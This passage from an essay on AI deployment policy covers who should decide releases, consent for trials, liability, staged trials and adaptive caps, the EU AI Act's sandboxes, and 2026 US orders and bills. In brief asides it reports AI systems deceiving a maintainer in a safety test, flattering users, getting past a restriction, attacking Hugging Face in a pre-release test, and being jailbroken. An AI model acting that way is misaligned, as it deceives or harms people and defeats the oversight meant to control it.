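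| Who decides | What they know best | What they gain | Whom they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, by choosing | How the system fits their own work and lives | Its benefits to themselves | Bystanders, and users with harms they do not notice |
| The developer | How the system works, and the records of its use | Sales, and a lead over competitors | People who are neither customers nor likely to sue |
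| A regulator | Evidence from several companies and from public complaints | Credit for preventing harm | People whom an earlier release would have helped |
| A panel of affected people | What a harm or benefit means in their own circumstances | Protection for their group | Anyone without a seat |

Leaving the decision to users lets them make different choices, which was the main point of the objections to paternalism. But each user sees only her own results, so most will not see a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

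The developer has everybody's results and can act fastest. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering four days after the rollout started. But it had released the update despite its testers' unease, and any developer earns more by widening a release than by holding it.

A regulator can demand evidence and stop a release even when it is profitable. Its officials are likely to be blamed if they approve a harmful system, but seldom if they delay one that would have helped people. Political leaders may be less cautious. President Trump regards the AI industry as an engine for the stock market and has encouraged it to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

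Panels can hear from people whom other decision-makers overlook, but only if they include those people. A panel of 12 drawn at random has a 54% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. A panel on a medical chatbot would therefore need reserved seats for the patients most at risk. Its members would also depend on whoever chose the evidence they saw.

Requiring all four to agree would stop more harmful releases but also more useful ones. Suppose each would approve a harmful system half the time and block a useful one a tenth of the time, and that their errors are independent. Together they would approve only 6% of harmful systems, but they would block 34% of useful ones. In practice their errors would often coincide, because all four rely on the developer's data.

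### People who have not agreed to take part

AI systems can affect people who, unlike their users, never chose to be involved. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer during a safety test. No company can ask permission from everyone its system might affect, so someone who answers to the public has to decide on bystanders' behalf when to widen a deployment.

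American rules dating from 1996 let researchers test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as those whose hearts have stopped. The researchers must consult the community where the trial will take place, announce their plans, and publish the results. An independent committee also monitors the trial. A city could ask the same of a robotaxi company before each new stage.

Users may not know that they are in a trial. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw, to test whether moods spread online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). They treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern. The effect on users was tiny, but Facebook had not asked them to take part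 or let them opt out.

Demanding consent for a trial but not for a full release would be odd, though, because a full release exposes everyone to the same change and the company learns less from it. Meyer and colleagues found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) that people often disapprove of a randomised comparison even when they would accept giving either option to everybody. Asking for consent can also bias the results, since those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

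A developer could reasonably match consent to the risk. For a new button colour, a general notice that the developer runs experiments is probably enough. If the change could affect a user's health, relationships or livelihood, the developer should ask first and let the user return to the old version at any time. But the user's consent does nothing for people who never used the chatbot, such as someone the user is quarrelling with.

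### Why taxes and liability can fail

Economists usually recommend making whoever harms bystanders pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this may not work for AI when developers are more optimistic than society about the risks and nobody else can observe the developers' beliefs.

Suppose a system is worth $10 to each user, who pays the developer that amount. Society expects each user to cause $16 of damage to other people, while the developer expects $4. If the law makes the developer pay for all damage after it happens, the developer expects to keep $6 per user and releases the system, while society expects a net loss of $6 per user. Liability would have stopped the release if the developer had also expected $16 of damage, but the developer decides based on its own estimate.

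The government could instead charge $16 per user in advance. This stops an immediate full release, but it does not get the size of the trial right. An optimistic developer thinks a trial will probably lead to a profitable release, so it accepts a larger loss on trial users than society would. The government would have to charge optimists more to correct this, but a developer that knew this would pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate can be right only on average, because a more optimistic developer would still enrol more people at that rate.

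In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator sets a maximum number of trial users when the expected harm is too high for immediate release. After the trial, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so wants a trial at least as large as the limit. Each one therefore enrols exactly the number allowed. In the model, this produces the best possible result for society, which a single tax rate per user generally cannot achieve.

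The two-step rule also works when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of liability stops growing at the point where it matters most. But according to Guerreiro and colleagues, liability performs well if developers know more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the risks, and courts can trace the damage to a particular system. Liability could also supplement a required trial by covering harms that the trial missed.

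### Users who pay for what harms them

The same model has a version with internalities, in which users ignore the harm a system does to them. Suppose a chatbot is worth $20 a month to a user before she counts $8 of harm, perhaps from lost skills or sleep. She would pay at most $12 if she took the harm into account, but up to $20 if she ignored it.

The higher price gives the developer less reason to hold back release. If each user causes $15 in damage that the developer suffers or has to pay for, release is unprofitable at a price of $12 but profitable at $20. The problem is worse if the harm to each user is $25, because an uninformed user would still pay $20 for a chatbot that an informed user would refuse even if it were free.

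Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that harm to users can make the developer's interests diverge from society's even more than harm to bystanders does. In their model, the developer bears a small share of the harm from a polluted public debate, as everyone does, but none of the harm from its customers' lost skills. The Turkish students who had practised with a chatbot would have given up more exam time for AI help than the comparison group, although the ordinary chatbot had lowered their marks. A company that set its prices by that demand would have had no sign that its product was harming students.

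In this version, the required trial and approval still give the best result if the regulator measures the harm that users overlook. The model treats misinformation and lack of self-control alike, but they may call for different responses. Publishing the trial's results could lower what a misinformed user is willing to pay from $20 to $12, so that the market again restrains deployment without anyone deciding for her. It would do less for a user who already knows that the chatbot keeps her up at night but struggles to stop using it.

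### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator makes two decisions. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for many decisions and propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale based on what it has learned so far, and the firm can expand freely up to that cap. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself.

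A much cruder rule than theirs shows how a cap on daily uses can depend on the evidence. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a system harms no more than 100 people a day. After 300,000 harmless uses, the rule of three implies a rate of harm of no more than 1 in 100,000, so the regulator can allow 10 million uses a day. After 3 million harmless uses, it can allow 100 million. If one of those 3 million uses had caused harm, the cap would be about 63 million. The rule works only for harms that appear quickly, so a regulator would also need to set a minimum time between increases.

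Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their speed limit is "robust", meaning that no other rule has a better worst-case result for society. The worst case depends on what the firm will discover privately and how eager it is to expand, neither of which the regulator knows.

If the firm knows no more than the regulator, society cannot do better than to let the regulator choose the scale. If the firm knows more, it may stop below the regulator's cap. The model assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society, because it gains more from success or bears less of the damage. If such a firm sees reason to stop, society would want it to stop too, so the firm's private knowledge can only help.

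The guarantee covers the worst case rather than the average one, so a regulator that understood a particular firm well might do better with another rule. The firm's extra knowledge also helps less if the firm profits from harm, as a company might if lonely customers grew dependent on its chatbot. Such a firm could learn that its product was harmful and still expand to the cap, which would leave society entirely dependent on what the regulator could find out.

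The speed limit is also "time-consistent", meaning the regulator never has a reason to replace it later, whatever happens. By contrast, if a regulator threatens to ban a useful product for ten years over one late report, it may not want to carry out the threat once the report is late, and a firm that expects this will ignore it. Under a speed limit, the regulator only has to enforce the cap it wants at the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, no other rule is both time-consistent and robust to every kind of firm they consider.

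To set the cap, a regulator would have to estimate the probability of harm, the benefits and damage at each scale, and how much it would learn by waiting or by allowing more use. It would also have to define scale. A cap on the number of customers would not have limited the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test before release. For agents, the number of copies running at once or their permissions may matter more. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate how high the cap should be, how it should be enforced and who should set it.

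Their cap can hold steady or rise but never fall, because they assume that nobody can reduce the technology's scale once it has grown. That assumption fits models whose weights have been downloaded, but a company can scale back a model that runs on its own servers, so a practical rule for hosted systems should also let the regulator lower the cap.

### What the models assume about the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's own beliefs about the risks, so their policy is best only if those beliefs are sound. In the example with a $10 benefit, suppose the developer was right and the expected damage was $4. A regulator that forbade release to 100 million people would cost society $600 million while believing it had saved the same amount.

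The American government's record in 2026 gives little reason to assume it will judge well. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak but did not stop GPT-5.6, for which testers had found universal jailbreaks. It may have had reasons to treat the two differently, but neither decision followed a published standard.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the results of a trial, but the company running the trial usually holds the data. California's regulator learned from another government body, rather than from Cruise, that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator that can approve a system but cannot inspect the records may have to rely on the developer's account of them.

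Regulators may also fail to serve the public because large firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Guerreiro and colleagues name it as a significant risk. Companies do try to shape the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought a bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

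Officials can also misuse their power against a company. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that early government review could be used against firms in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would guard against both favouritism and retaliation, though an urgent recall may not leave time for them.

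### Sandboxes and real-world tests in Europe

Under Article 57 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, national authorities run regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop and test a system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. The UK's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage. The authority can stop a test if there is no adequate way to reduce a serious risk. At the end, it writes a report that the company can use as evidence that it complies with the law.

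Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the authority for approval. A test can last six months and can be extended by up to six more if the company explains why it needs the extra time. With some exceptions for law enforcement, participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

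These limits allow much more time than the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. In the earlier example of a harm that takes six months to appear on average, 63% of cases would appear during a six-month test, compared with 7% in 13 days.

Guerreiro and colleagues consider Europe's approach close to the one their model recommends, but it differs in two important ways. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and leaving one does not lead to a general decision to approve or withdraw the system. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company checks its own compliance. Article 60 applies only to particular high-risk uses, so it does not require a trial before a company releases a general chatbot.

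The Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, revised the Act's timetable. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

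### The American order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invited developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. The access would last up to 30 days (a draft had allowed 90) and come before the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners, so the government would help decide who took part in the first outside stage.

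Under President Trump's executive order on AI models, the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to set the threshold for which models are covered. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance. But before the month ended, the government had taken Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers.

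Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by late July the White House had sent a draft to the frontier companies for comment, but not to the public. The administration finalised the framework in August. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were large, while most open-source developers had been left out.

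Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them. But they should publish the review procedure. Otherwise, a small company cannot prepare for review, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

The administration has since relied on further agreements with the industry. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external safety audits. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

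### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace voluntary review with law. None had passed by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving states free to adopt stronger rules. Hashim and colleagues describe these main differences:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Rules for release | Limits on the pace of development |
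|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government must approve each advanced model | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet binding government standards | The regulator can require them |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to the licensing that the June order ruled out. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Its advantage would be a legal process visible to companies and the public.

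Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. Testing before internal use could matter for systems like OpenAI's long-running model, which got past a restriction while only employees had access. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

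The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap could apply to development as well as deployment, but capability is harder to measure than the number of users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related limit on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The limit could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor. Some safety experts replied that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

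All three bills would let the government refuse a release, which resembles the second step in Guerreiro and colleagues' policy. The bills' main provisions have no clear counterpart to the first step, a public trial with a limited number of users. A model could therefore go straight from evaluators to everyone, without a stage that might reveal harms that appear only in ordinary use. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately.

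### Keeping the choice with users

When harms fall mainly on the user, helping people choose for themselves may work as well as having a regulator decide, and it lets people with different needs choose differently. A trial period is useful only if leaving is easy. The company should keep the previous version or a human alternative available, let people take their saved work with them, and end the subscription unless the user renews it. With automatic renewal, a company cannot tell satisfied customers from those who forgot to cancel.

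The period must also be long enough for first impressions to fade. Consumers in the European Union generally have 14 days to cancel a service they buy online. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the warmest chatbots lost most of their extra appeal over four weeks, so many users would still have felt that appeal when their right to cancel ran out. A second chance to leave after three months, with a refund for the unused time, would suit an AI companion or a study tool better.

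Users can learn things from published trial results that they can't learn from their own experience, especially if the developer reports the results separately for groups that respond differently. If a student learns that an assistant helped students who asked for explanations but not those who asked for answers, she can change how she uses it.

Permission to deploy a system can also expire. European regulators sometimes approve a medicine on incomplete evidence for one year at a time, and the maker must keep supplying data to renew the approval. Permission to deploy an AI system could likewise lapse on a set date unless the developer shows that the benefits have lasted. This would put the burden of proof on the developer and could catch harms that develop too slowly to appear in a short trial.

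Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies that would come up for renewal every ten years, with board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The board seats would give some affected people a voice inside the company. But companies release new models every few months, so ten years is far too long between reviews of any one system. Reviewing each widely used system every six or twelve months, and after any major update, would fit the technology better. The reviews would also need to include people who had stopped using the system and bystanders who had never used it.
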